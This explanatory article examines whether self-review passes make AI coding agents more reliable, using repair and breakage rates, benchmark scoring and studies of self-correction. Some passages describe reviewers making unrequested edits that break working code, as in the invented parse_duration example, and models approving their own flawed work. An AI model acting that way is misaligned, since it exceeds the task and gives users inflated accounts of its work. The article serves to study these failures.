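# Do self-review passes make coding agents more reliable?

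## What a self-review pass is

A self-review pass is an extra step after an AI coding agent finishes a change to a program and before anyone accepts it. The same agent, or another instance of the same language model, checks the change for faults and may revise it. Developers add the step with a one-line instruction or a built-in command, and some teams now run agent reviews routinely. They hope to get more changes that do what the user asked without damaging anything else. It is uncertain whether the step achieves this, because a reviewer that can edit the code may break parts that worked as well as fix faults.

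### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps to complete a software task. The model only produces text, and a surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request. The model responds with either a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory, or a final message to the user, which ends the loop. If the response is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. After a test run, for example, the prompt might include the line "2 failed, 14 passed" (an example from *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of UT Austin course slides), and the model uses that prompt to choose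 its next step. One user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

Bolin explains that when a user sends a follow-up request in the same conversation, the new prompt includes the earlier messages and tool calls, although Codex condenses them once they grow too long. An agent told to "now review what you did" therefore still has its original reasoning in its context, along with its own statement that the job was done.

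At the end of a task, an agent submits a set of code changes called a patch. A patch usually marks each removed line with a minus sign and each added line with a plus sign.

### How benchmarks score a patch

Researchers mostly judge patches with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic score. The best-known is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). Its tasks come from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, narrowed to the 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and included tests. For each task, the agent gets the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix, which averages about 438,000 lines. The human fixes change an average of 33 lines.

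To score a patch, the benchmark software applies it to the codebase and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed, and every task has at least one. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix. They check that the patch hasn't broken existing behaviour, and the median task has 51 of them. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) states that the agent does not see the tests and that both groups must pass. There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the issue but fails one pass-to-pass test scores the same as no patch.

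"Correct" here means "passes the hidden tests", which is not quite the same as "does what the user wanted". The difference mattered little in 2023, when the best model Jimenez and colleagues tried resolved 1.96% of the tasks, but it matters more now. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human developers screened for fairness. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, OpenAI (2026) audited 138 of these tasks that one of its models often failed. It found serious flaws in the tests or task descriptions for 59.4% of the audited tasks, as well as signs that models had seen some of the answers in training.

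*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) offered a harder replacement, with 1,865 longer tasks from 41 projects. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reported that pass rates on its public portion rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were also broken. In one broken task, the instructions showed a line starting with one space, but the hidden tests required two. Other tasks had tests that checked too little, so incomplete patches passed. Either flaw can make a study of review passes less accurate, because the tests may count a harmless edit as a breakage or fail to register a real repair.

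### One bug fix, reviewed

An invented example shows what the pass does. Suppose a scheduling library has a function, `parse_duration`, that turns text such as "1h30m" into a number of minutes. A user complains that "45m" and "2h" raise an error. The agent finds the function, sees that its pattern demands both an hours part and a minutes part, and makes each part optional:

```diff
-PATTERN = re.compile(r"(\d+)h(\d+)m")
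+PATTERN = re.compile(r"(?:(\d+)h)?(?:(\d+)m)?")
 
 def parse_duration(text):
     match = PATTERN.fullmatch(text)
     if match is None:
         raise ValueError(text)
     hours, minutes = match.groups()
-    return int(hours) * 60 + int(minutes)
+    return int(hours or 0) * 60 + int(minutes or 0)
```

The agent tries "45m" and "2h", gets 45 and 120, and reports that it has fixed the bug. The patch does fix that bug, but it introduces another. Both parts of the pattern are now optional, so an empty string matches it, and the function returns 0 where it used to raise an error.

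The model then receives the review prompt: "Review the change you just made against the issue. List any faults, then fix them." It rereads its patch and returns two findings. The first is a real fault: empty text gives 0. The second is that the function accepts "0h90m", although an hour has only sixty minutes. This is a false alarm, a reported fault that isn't one, because the function always accepted such input, the user never complained about it, and other parts of the library rely on it. The agent acts on both findings, adding checks that reject empty text and minutes above 59, then resubmits the patch.

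The table below shows how each version does on five hidden tests. An extra column shows how the code would have done if the reviewer had fixed only the empty-text fault.

| Hidden test | Original code | First patch | After both edits | After the empty-text edit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "45m" gives 45 | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| "2h" gives 120 | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| "1h30m" gives 90 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
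| "0h90m" gives 90 | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Empty text raises an error | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| **Patch as a whole** | – | wrong | wrong | correct |

The reviewer found and fixed a real fault, but the patch is still unacceptable because it includes the sixty-minute check. That check is an unrequested change, which is an edit that neither the task nor a valid review finding called for.

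A review pass can have four outcomes. It may repair a wrong patch, as in the last column, or leave it wrong, either because the reviewer missed the fault or because it replaced one fault with another. If the agent had handled empty text properly, its patch would have been correct before the review. A reviewer that left that patch alone or made only harmless edits would have kept it correct, while one that added the sixty-minute check would have broken it. A pass's repair rate is the share of wrong patches it corrects, and its breakage rate is the share of correct patches it breaks. A list of findings is not enough to calculate either rate, because it does not record which patches were correct before the review.

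### Four design choices

Review passes differ in who does the review, what evidence the reviewer uses, what the reviewer is allowed to do, and how many rounds there are. Results for one arrangement may not apply to another.

The easiest reviewer to arrange is the agent itself, in the same session. UT Austin's *Orchestration patterns*, from the same course, gives the typical prompt ("Did you miss anything?") and a reason for distrusting it: the agent's earlier choices are still in the conversation, so "agreement is the easy continuation". The slides recommend fresh-context review, in which the same model works in a new session, without the conversation in which the code was written. The developer saves the patch to a file and starts the new session with that file and review instructions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, includes a version of this in its `/code-review` command, which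 normally runs in the background with its own context window. Cross-model review gives the patch to a different model from the one that wrote it. The theory, set out in UT Austin's *Cross model verification*, is that models from the same family share blind spots. This is not strictly self-review, but it is the obvious comparison. The slides give arguments for these arrangements but no measurements of how well they work.

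Self-review passes also differ in the evidence available to the reviewer. It may have only the patch and its own judgement. Researchers call revision on that basis intrinsic self-correction, and many doubt that it works. Or it may have outside evidence, meaning information that the model did not produce by judgement alone, such as test results, error traces or compiler output. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes self-feedback from external feedback, and notes that code is well suited to external feedback because a compiler or interpreter easily supplies it. In the `parse_duration` case, a reviewer could have run the old and new versions side by side. The comparison would have exposed the change in how the function treats empty text. It would also have shown that "0h90m" had worked all along, which might have dispelled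 the false alarm. Anthropic's hosted Code Review service includes a similar step, checking candidate findings against the code's actual behaviour before posting them.

A report-only review lists findings but may not edit the code. Anthropic's hosted service, for example, comments on a pull request but neither approves nor blocks it. Its local command also reports by default and edits files only if the user adds `--fix`. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, Codex also posts its findings first, and the user can then ask for a fix in another comment. A report-only review cannot break a correct patch by itself, but whoever acts on its false alarms still can. The restriction gives a person a chance to intervene before that happens.

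Finally, a self-review pass may run once, repeat up to a fixed limit, or repeat until some condition holds. O'Reilly's *Loop engineering* describes a `/goal` command, available in both Claude Code and Codex, that keeps the agent working until a stated condition is true, such as all the tests in a given folder passing. In Claude Code, a separate small model checks the condition after every turn. If the process stops only when the reviewer has no more complaints, it may drag on, because a model can nearly always find something to improve. Anthropic suggests telling its reviewer to hold back new minor comments after the first round, to stop a one-line fix from "reaching round seven on style alone". A team that requests a review after every update to a pull request also pays each time, and Anthropic puts the average hosted review at $15 to $25 and 20 minutes.

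### Where the practice came from

Two papers from March 2023 did much to popularise the idea. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a single model write a draft, criticise it and revise it, for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks, the revised outputs beat the first drafts by about 20 percentage points on average. The method needed only three prompts, with no training or second model, so anyone with access to a chatbot could copy it. But in the two code tasks in the main comparison, the model's code was scored on speed and readability, not on whether bugs were fixed. On mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, GPT-4's accuracy went from 92.9% to 93.1%. When ChatGPT reviewed its own working, it answered "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

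In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent wrote its own small tests, ran them, described what had gone wrong and tried again. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, this raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80% to 91%, a record at the time and the paper's best-known result. On MBPP, a similar Python benchmark, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. On 50 hard Rust problems, the full method raised accuracy from 60% to 68%, but reflection without the tests lowered it from 60% to 52%. Shinn and colleagues concluded that without tests the agent could not tell whether its code was already right, so it kept making harmful edits.

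Those were 2023 models working on single functions, and today's agents handle whole projects, but the difficulty remains. A review pass can fix real faults and still leave the share of correct patches unchanged or lower. A developer needs to know whether the pass repairs more patches than it breaks, and by enough to justify its cost.

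## When one more revision raises the share of correct patches

The effect of a review pass depends on how good the reviewer is and on how many correct and wrong patches the agent produces, because the pass can repair only wrong patches and break only correct ones. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) presents this as a short calculation for coding agents.

### The arithmetic of one pass

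Let q be the share of patches that are correct before the pass, α the repair rate and β the breakage rate. Of the correct patches, a share 1 − β stay correct. Of the wrong ones, a share α become correct. The new share of correct patches is q(1 − β) + (1 − q)α, and subtracting the old share gives the change:

change in q = (1 − q)α − qβ

The pass helps if the repairs, (1 − q)α, outnumber the breakages, qβ, which happens when q < α/(α + β). If an agent's share of correct patches is already above this break-even accuracy, another pass will on average break more patches than it repairs.

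Suppose a reviewer repairs 10% of wrong patches and breaks 3% of correct ones. It breaks even when 0.10/0.13, or about 77%, of the agent's patches are already correct. The table shows its effect on 100 patches from agents of different quality. The last column gives the repair rate that a reviewer with the same 3% breakage rate would need to break even.

| Correct before | Repaired | Broken | Correct after | Repair rate needed |
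|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.5 | 0.75 | 31.75 | 1% |
| 50 | 5 | 1.5 | 53.5 | 3% |
| 80 | 2 | 2.4 | 79.6 | 12% |
| 95 | 0.5 | 2.85 | 92.65 | 57% |

Every row uses the same reviewer. It raises the share of correct patches for the agent that is right half the time and slightly lowers it for the agent that is right 80% of the time, because only 20 of the better agent's 100 patches need repair and the reviewer can break the other 80.

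In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) derives the same equation for any extra model call and points out that it is an accounting identity, not a hypothesis about how models behave. It holds for any set of tasks whose results are known before and after the call. An agent that is right a fraction q of the time breaks even when the repair rate is q/(1 − q) times the breakage rate. That multiple is 3 for an agent that is right 75% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. At 95%, a reviewer that breaks more than one in 19 correct patches lowers the share of correct patches even if it repairs every wrong one.

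Revision can help a model more when fewer of its first answers are correct, even if it breaks a larger share of those correct answers. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open-weight models revise their own answers to reading, arithmetic and causal reasoning questions. Llama-3.1-8B started with 17% of its arithmetic answers correct, and Llama-3.1-70B started with 89% of its reading answers correct. Both repaired 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model broke 19.1% of its correct answers and the larger one broke 5.4%, but revision raised the smaller model's accuracy by 25.5 percentage points and lowered the larger one's by 1.1.

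This is a reason to be careful with old results on review passes. Scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled in eight months. Over that period, a reviewer with the rates in the table would have gone from adding 7 points to subtracting about 0.4. In practice the rates would probably have changed too, since newer models also review differently.

Break-even accuracy assumes that one broken patch cancels one repaired patch and that the pass is free. Zhang's more general formula multiplies the harm by a weight λ and subtracts the cost of the extra computation. Without the cost term, the break-even point becomes α/(α + λβ). If a team thinks breaking a working patch is twice as bad as failing to repair a faulty one, λ is 2 and the example reviewer's break-even accuracy drops from 77% to 62.5%. Cost can matter even when the pass clearly helps. At $20 a review, roughly what Anthropic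 quotes for its hosted service, reviewing 100 patches from the half-right agent costs $2,000 and yields 3.5 more correct patches, or about $570 each.

### What goes into each rate

To repair a patch, a reviewer normally has to notice that something is wrong, find the cause and write a fix that leaves no other fault. The repair rate, α, is the product of the success rates at these steps. If the reviewer notices 40% of faulty patches, correctly diagnoses half of those and properly fixes half of the ones it diagnoses, α is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%.

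A reviewer breaks correct patches mainly by acting on false alarms, like the sixty-minute check in `parse_duration`, or by making unrequested edits. If it acts on false alarms in 10% of correct patches and a fifth of those edits break the patch, they add 2 percentage points to β. If unrequested edits break another 1% of correct patches, β is 3%.

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, used a similar split to find which step limited an automatic checker. Their program compared models' chemical claims with databases and, when a claim failed, gave the model the correct value. The models repaired 80% to 97% of the flagged errors, but the program flagged between 19% and 94% of errors, depending on the type of claim, so detection was the main limit. For molecular formulas, where 22% of the original answers were wrong, multiplying the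 measured rates predicted that 4.5% would still be wrong after correction, and the actual figure was 4%.

But better detection alone is not enough. Polat and colleagues added a second detector for one type of claim, formation energies, which raised detection from 19% to about 94%, but accuracy didn't improve. The new detector could identify inconsistent answers but couldn't supply the right value, and it also flagged 94% of one model's correct answers. A code reviewer is usually between these two cases, because a failing test may show what the output should have been but not which line to change.

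A model can also repair an error without going through the three steps. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model recognised 10% of its errors but corrected 29% of them when told to try again, while GPT-3.5 recognised 82% and corrected 27%. The Claude model apparently solved some problems afresh and got them right the second time. A coding agent can do the same by rewriting a function whose fault it never spotted. This is risky because an agent that rewrites code without knowing whether it is faulty will also rewrite correct code.

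A developer's setup choices for the pass affect different parts of the two rates. Starting a fresh session mainly affects whether the reviewer notices errors, but a fresh reviewer doesn't know why the author made each choice, so it could raise more false alarms. Restricting edits to lines named in a finding reduces unrequested changes. If the review only reports findings, both rates depend on which ones somebody acts on.

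Outside evidence can help a model repair more wrong answers and break fewer correct ones. Running the old and new versions of `parse_duration` side by side could have provided such evidence. *AMTFV* (2026), a system that checks mathematical answers with tools, repaired 18.4% of wrong answers and broke 2.8% of correct ones. An earlier method, ProgCo, repaired 9.4% and broke 3.7%. Extra material that isn't evidence can make revision worse. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 short Python programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material written by another model, Mistral, it broke 100.

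The wording of the instruction matters as well. Zhang tried five revision prompts on 11 models answering yes-or-no reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and prompts that pushed the model harder to change its answer added more new errors than corrections. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) instructs its reviser to "maintain the original logic" if the critique found no errors, but still requires a newly written solution. Rewriting a correct patch could introduce a mistake, a risk that a coding agent avoids if it can answer "no change" instead.

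### What happens over several rounds

If α and β stay the same from round to round, each round closes a fixed fraction, α + β, of the gap between the current share of correct patches and the break-even accuracy. With the example reviewer, that fraction is 13%. An agent that starts at 50% rises to 53.5% after one round, 56.5% after two and 63.5% after five. One that starts at 80% falls to 79.6% after one round and 78.5% after five. With more rounds, both approach the break-even accuracy of about 77%.

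The share of correct patches stops changing there, but the reviewer keeps editing. In each further round it repairs about 2.3 patches in 100 and breaks about 2.3 others. A developer who watched only the overall score might think the loop had finished, but each round still replaces some failures with others and costs as much as before.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this curve in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and found that it fitted well over five rounds of revision by eight models on eight benchmarks, including the HumanEval coding problems. Llama3-8B's rates stayed almost constant over the rounds, and it reached the same final accuracy whether it started with all wrong answers, all correct ones or a mixture. They also tested the special case where β is zero, by not letting the model revise an answer once it was correct. Accuracy then climbs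 towards 100%, however low the repair rate, as long as it is above zero for every task. A loop that rejects any edit that fails the tests is appealing for this reason, though real tests catch only some breakages.

A coding agent is likely to behave less regularly, because faults differ in how hard they are to find and a reviewer repairs the easy ones first. Take 100 patches, of which 70 are correct. Suppose that 6 of the 30 wrong patches have a fault the reviewer has an even chance of repairing, while the other 24 have faults it never finds. In the first round it repairs 3 patches, so α is 10%, and at a 3% breakage rate it breaks 2.1, which leaves a small net gain. In the second round only 3 of the easy faults are left, so it repairs 1.5 of them and breaks about 2.1 more patches. The second round therefore reduces the number of correct patches unless the reviewer also repairs much of the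 damage it did in the first.

Revision could likewise break the most fragile correct patches first, leaving sturdier ones, so β might fall too. The conversation history could also matter, because Yang and colleagues gave the model only its latest answer each time, while an agent reviewing in one long session sees all its previous attempts and criticisms.

The evidence on later rounds is mixed. *KOR-Bench* (2024), a set of reasoning puzzles, allowed up to five rounds and reported most of the improvement in the first two. That fits the easy-faults explanation but doesn't prove it, because gains also shrink when the rates are constant. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), small models kept correcting wrong answers in later rounds and spoiled few correct ones. It is sensible to assume that a rate measured in the first round applies only to that round.

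### Why two copies of a reviewer are not two independent checks

A team might try to catch more faults by running two reviewers and leaving a patch alone only if both accept it. Call the shares of wrong patches that they accept f₁ and f₂. If their mistakes were unrelated, the share that got past both would be f₁ × f₂. Gao and colleagues add a term for the mistakes they share:

joint false acceptance = f₁f₂ + D

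D is how much more often the reviewers accept the same wrong patches than they would by chance. It is zero if their errors are independent.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works through a case in which each check accepts 30% of wrong answers. If two checks were independent, both would accept 9% of wrong answers. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors adds 6.3 percentage points (D = 0.063), which raises the share to 15.3%. If the two checks made exactly the same mistakes, the share would stay at 30%, because the second check would reject no wrong answers that the first had accepted.

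Suppose there are 50 correct patches and 50 wrong ones, and reviewers never reject a correct patch. If one reviewer accepts 15 of the wrong patches, 77% of the accepted patches are correct. Adding a second, equally accurate reviewer raises that to 92% if their errors are independent, but only to 87% if their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Assuming independence causes a larger relative error as the team adds reviewers. With ten, it would underestimate the chance that they all accept a wrong patch by a factor of about 3,000.

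This happens whenever some faults are harder to see than others, even if the reviewers don't influence each other. The wrong patches that get past the first reviewer are mostly the ones with hard-to-see faults, so a second copy of the same model faces a harder set. Han also shows that a true blind spot limits how much extra copies can help. If the model always accepts a fifth of the wrong patches, at least 10 of the 50 in this example will get through however many copies review them, and at most 83% of accepted patches will be correct.

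Using a different model should lower D, but the result also depends on how often each reviewer accepts wrong patches. Suppose the first reviewer accepts 30% of them, and a second from another family accepts 60%, with errors independent of the first's. Both then accept 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%, of wrong patches, which is worse than the 15.3% for two correlated copies of the better model. Gao and colleagues found this trade-off in their measurements, where the reviewer from another family made fairly independent errors but many more of them.

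Even quite different agents share some faults. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which separate programmers wrote the same missile-defence program. The researchers collected 48 versions from coding agents that differed in harness, model and programming language, and ran each on a million test inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. The researchers traced many of these shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which would mislead a reviewer as easily as an author. Taking a majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

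Adding a second reviewer also increases false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of correct patches and their errors are independent, 19% of correct patches will get at least one rejection. When each rejection sends the agent back to edit the code, the extra reviewer increases β as well as α. Shared errors help slightly here, because two reviewers that raise the same false alarms send fewer correct patches back for revision.

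### Spending the same budget another way

Review should be compared with more than a single unreviewed attempt, because the money spent on it could have been used elsewhere. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, argued that the proper comparison is with fresh, independent attempts at the same total cost. A fresh attempt leaves the existing patch intact, but choosing between the two is difficult.

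Suppose an agent makes two attempts at each of 100 tasks. Each attempt gets 80 tasks right, and both succeed on 74 of them. Each attempt succeeds alone on 6 tasks, so the choice between the two patches matters on 12. Choosing by coin toss gives 80 correct patches on average, the same as a single attempt. Choosing correctly three times out of four gives 83, and choosing perfectly gives 86. The example reviewer started with the same 80 correct patches and finished with 79.6.

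A fresh attempt usually costs more than a review, so the two should be compared at equal cost. If an attempt costs three times as much, the money spent reviewing 100 patches would pay for about 33 second attempts. If the choice between the two versions is correct three times out of four, those attempts would add about one correct patch, or less after counting the cost of comparing versions. Second attempts then have only a small advantage, which a slightly better reviewer would reverse.

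Olausson and colleagues found that repairing programs sometimes worked better than making fresh attempts and sometimes worked worse. With GPT-4 on a set of programming problems, ten first attempts with one repair each had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh attempts. Two first attempts with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 fresh attempts. The researchers could use the full set of scoring tests to pick out a correct program, which made fresh attempts look better than they would in a project with few tests. They also noticed that repair and fresh attempts tend to succeed on the same tasks, so a successful repair is weak evidence for the review pass.

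The developer could also spend the money on longer reasoning before the agent submits its patch. If that raised the share of correct patches from 80% to 81%, it would help more than the example reviewer. It would also weaken the case for adding a review afterwards, since the agent would be further above the break-even point.

### The missing numbers

Whether another revision helps depends on α and β, which a developer can't derive from the equations or look up for a given model. Reitich stresses that they depend on the combination of the model, its instructions, the information it receives, the tasks and the definition of success. On 500 arithmetic problems, showing Llama 3.2 a solution by Mistral repaired 32 wrong answers and broke 114 correct ones. Showing Mistral a solution by Llama 3.2 repaired 263 and broke 10.

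Even for a fixed arrangement, the accuracy of predictions depends on the mix of tasks. Reitich estimated the two rates on one batch of arithmetic problems and used them to predict accuracy on another. The predictions were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points when the mix of difficulty was the same, but by 7.1 points when the new batch had problems of only one difficulty level. Estimating separate rates for each level reduced that error to 3.8 points. Likewise, rates from a month of small bug fixes may poorly predict results for a month of large refactoring jobs.

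Published scores often don't show how many wrong answers a revision repaired or how many correct ones it broke, because many studies report only the totals before and after. In one well-known test, GPT-4 had 191 of 200 mathematics answers right before reviewing them and 183 afterwards. As Reitich points out, it might have repaired none of its nine wrong answers and broken eight correct ones, or repaired all nine and broken 17.

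## Experiments in which the model reviews without outside evidence

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the test in which GPT-4 went from 191 correct maths answers to 183. The models it tested are now out of date, but later studies still use its method and its criticisms of earlier work.

### Accuracy before and after a review

Huang and colleagues gave four models grade-school maths problems and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Two of the models also answered trivia questions that require combining several facts. GPT-3.5 answered the full sets, and the other models mostly answered samples of 200 questions. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and used its own criticism to answer again. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received the instruction "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer".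 None of the models had tools or an answer key.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column is the smallest breakage rate that could explain the first-round drop, assuming the review repaired nothing.

| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two | Lowest possible β, round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 1% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 50% |
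| GPT-4, maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 4% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, maths | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 4% |
| Llama-2, maths | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | 30% |

On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a correct one with a wrong one than the reverse. In one example, it correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When prompted to find problems, it wrongly identified a mistake and changed the answer. Review was riskier on the multiple-choice questions because a model prompted to find a fault could switch to a wrong option that looked plausible.

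Telling the model to "find problems" implies that there are some, so Huang and colleagues tried three other wordings on GPT-4-Turbo. None raised accuracy on either set of questions. With the mildest, an instruction to verify whether the answer was correct, maths accuracy fell by only half a point.

### Loops that stop at the right answer

Earlier studies had reported large gains on the same kinds of question. Huang and colleagues traced many of those gains to the studies' software, which checked each answer against the answer key and ended the review loop as soon as the two matched. When Huang and colleagues used the same stopping rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on maths questions and from 75.8% to 89.7% on everyday knowledge questions.

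This rule sets the breakage rate to zero, so even guessing looks like self-correction. The everyday-knowledge questions have five options each. If a program replaced each GPT-3.5 answer that the key marked wrong with a random pick from the untried options, two rounds would fix half of the wrong answers on average. That would raise the score from 75.8% to 87.9%, nearly as high as GPT-3.5's score with real reviews.

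The equivalent mistake with code is to run the hidden tests after every review and keep the first version that passes. A study can legitimately let the agent run tests that a developer would also have. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) separates two stopping rules for code generation. Under the first, the model rewrites a function until a measure of its uncertainty falls below a threshold. Under the second, it rewrites the function until it passes all the test cases. Both rules allow up to five attempts, but a developer without tests can use only the first.

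### Weak first answers

Review can also appear to help because the first prompt left out a requirement that the review prompt includes. One Self-Refine task was to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't make clear that the model had to use all of them, but the review prompt did, and coverage of the words rose from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt and got 82% without any review. Adding the review then lowered coverage to 75%. Similarly, if a review prompt tells a coding agent to preserve existing behaviour and handle empty input, a fair test would include those instructions in the original task as well.

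Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and classified experiments by these two problems. They call a design "unrealistic" if it uses information that nobody would have in practice, such as the answer key. They call it "unfair" if the first answer is worse than the model could have produced with the same information and effort. They also separate the question of whether review improves an answer from whether it beats other uses of the same computation. Huang and colleagues made the latter comparison with GPT-3.5. Three copies that debated their maths answers over two rounds scored 83.0%, using nine responses per question, while taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

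Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing case of a model improving its answers to general tasks through prompting alone. They did find three conditions under which self-correction works:

- The model gets reliable outside feedback.
- Developers have trained it to correct itself, using a large amount of data.
- The task is unusually easy to check, for example because the answer breaks down into parts that the model can verify one at a time.

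A patch that makes the same small change in many places might meet the third condition. An ordinary bug fix is less likely to, because whether one line is right depends on the others.

### Finding an error is harder than fixing it

Kamoi and colleagues identified the criticism step as the weak point. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) had tested that step directly in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2, a Google model, wrote for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. They marked the first wrong step, if there was one, in each solution. The errors were plain enough that human annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where they were. In one, the model drops a word from the list it is sorting. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested,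 found the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there wasn't one, in only 53% of cases.

The researchers next showed PaLM 2 where its mistake was and had it continue from that point. Depending on the puzzle, it corrected 18% to 44% of wrong answers and made 0% to 11% of correct ones wrong. (A solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer.) When the researchers pointed to a random step instead, the model corrected 5% to 22% of wrong answers and made 7% to 16% of correct ones wrong. The percentages for correct answers are rough because most of the puzzles had only 45 correct answers.

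Review can still lower accuracy when the model is told where its mistake is. On the object-tracking puzzle, PaLM 2 repaired 43.9% of wrong answers and broke 6.7% of correct ones, which gives a break-even accuracy of 87%, above which review does more harm than good. Tyen and colleagues calculated that these rates would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but lower it from 99% to 92.8%.

When the models judged each step separately, or reasoned at length about each one, they became much worse at recognising solutions that had no mistakes. Tyen and colleagues suggest that this is because every extra check is another chance to report a mistake. A reviewer that goes through a patch line by line might raise more false alarms for the same reason.

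Models released after 2023 also had this difficulty. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find the first wrong step in a maths solution even when they were given the reference solution.

### Later tests, on code and on reasoning models

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven correction methods on CorrectBench, a collection of tasks. It reports code results for two methods that rely on the model's own judgement, using the short Python functions of HumanEval. In RCI, the model is prompted to find problems with its answer and then improve it. In CoVe, the model writes questions that would check its answer, answers them separately and then revises the original answer. The table shows the percentage of functions that passed their tests before correction, and the change in percentage points after each method.

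| Model | First answer | RCI | CoVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.4 | −6.5 | −10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.2 | −4.7 | +25.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.1 | −21.1 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.1 | −6.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.3 | −2.2 | +3.7 |
| GPT-4o | 77.0 | +4.3 | +8.6 |
| QWQ-32B | 19.9 | −7.0 | +36.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.7 | −2.3 | −9.1 |
| **Average** | 72.7 | −5.3 | +4.3 |

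RCI made eight of the nine models worse. CoVe's average gain comes almost entirely from QWQ-32B, and is only 0.2 points without that model. QWQ-32B is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Its first score of 20% is so low for such a model that badly formatted answers may explain part of the later gain. The study used only about 100 problems from each dataset and gave no error bars for these scores, so changes of a few points could be chance.

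CorrectBench's reasoning results look better. CoVe raised average accuracy from 61% to 71% on one set of maths word problems and from 19% to 37% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. But GPQA normally offers four options, so the first answers scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Kamoi and colleagues call comparisons with such weak baselines unfair. On three of the reasoning sets, Tie and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet with CoVe repaired 40.8% of wrong answers and broke 7.5% of correct ones, which gives a break-even accuracy of about 84%. They did not report these rates for code.

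Tie and colleagues concluded that reasoning models gain little from an added review, because they already check their work while producing the first answer. Zhang's 2026 results only partly support this. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model from Microsoft, initially got 1,220 of 1,319 maths problems right. In revision, it repaired 27 of its 99 wrong answers but broke 31 of the correct ones. Those rates give a break-even accuracy of 91.5%, just below the model's starting accuracy of 92.5%, so revision slightly lowered its score. On causal reasoning questions, where the model started at 64%, revision added 7.3 points. The maths result may understate what the model can do, because about half of its first attempts hit a limit on reasoning length.

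Across all the models, Zhang found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on maths and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. So "models cannot self-correct" is too strong as a general claim about newer models, although none of these tasks involved code.

One of Zhang's models, OLMo-3-7B, failed in the opposite way. It had to state whether to keep or change each maths answer, and an unclear reply counted as "keep". The same 533 of its 1,319 answers were right before and after the review.

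### Training a model to revise

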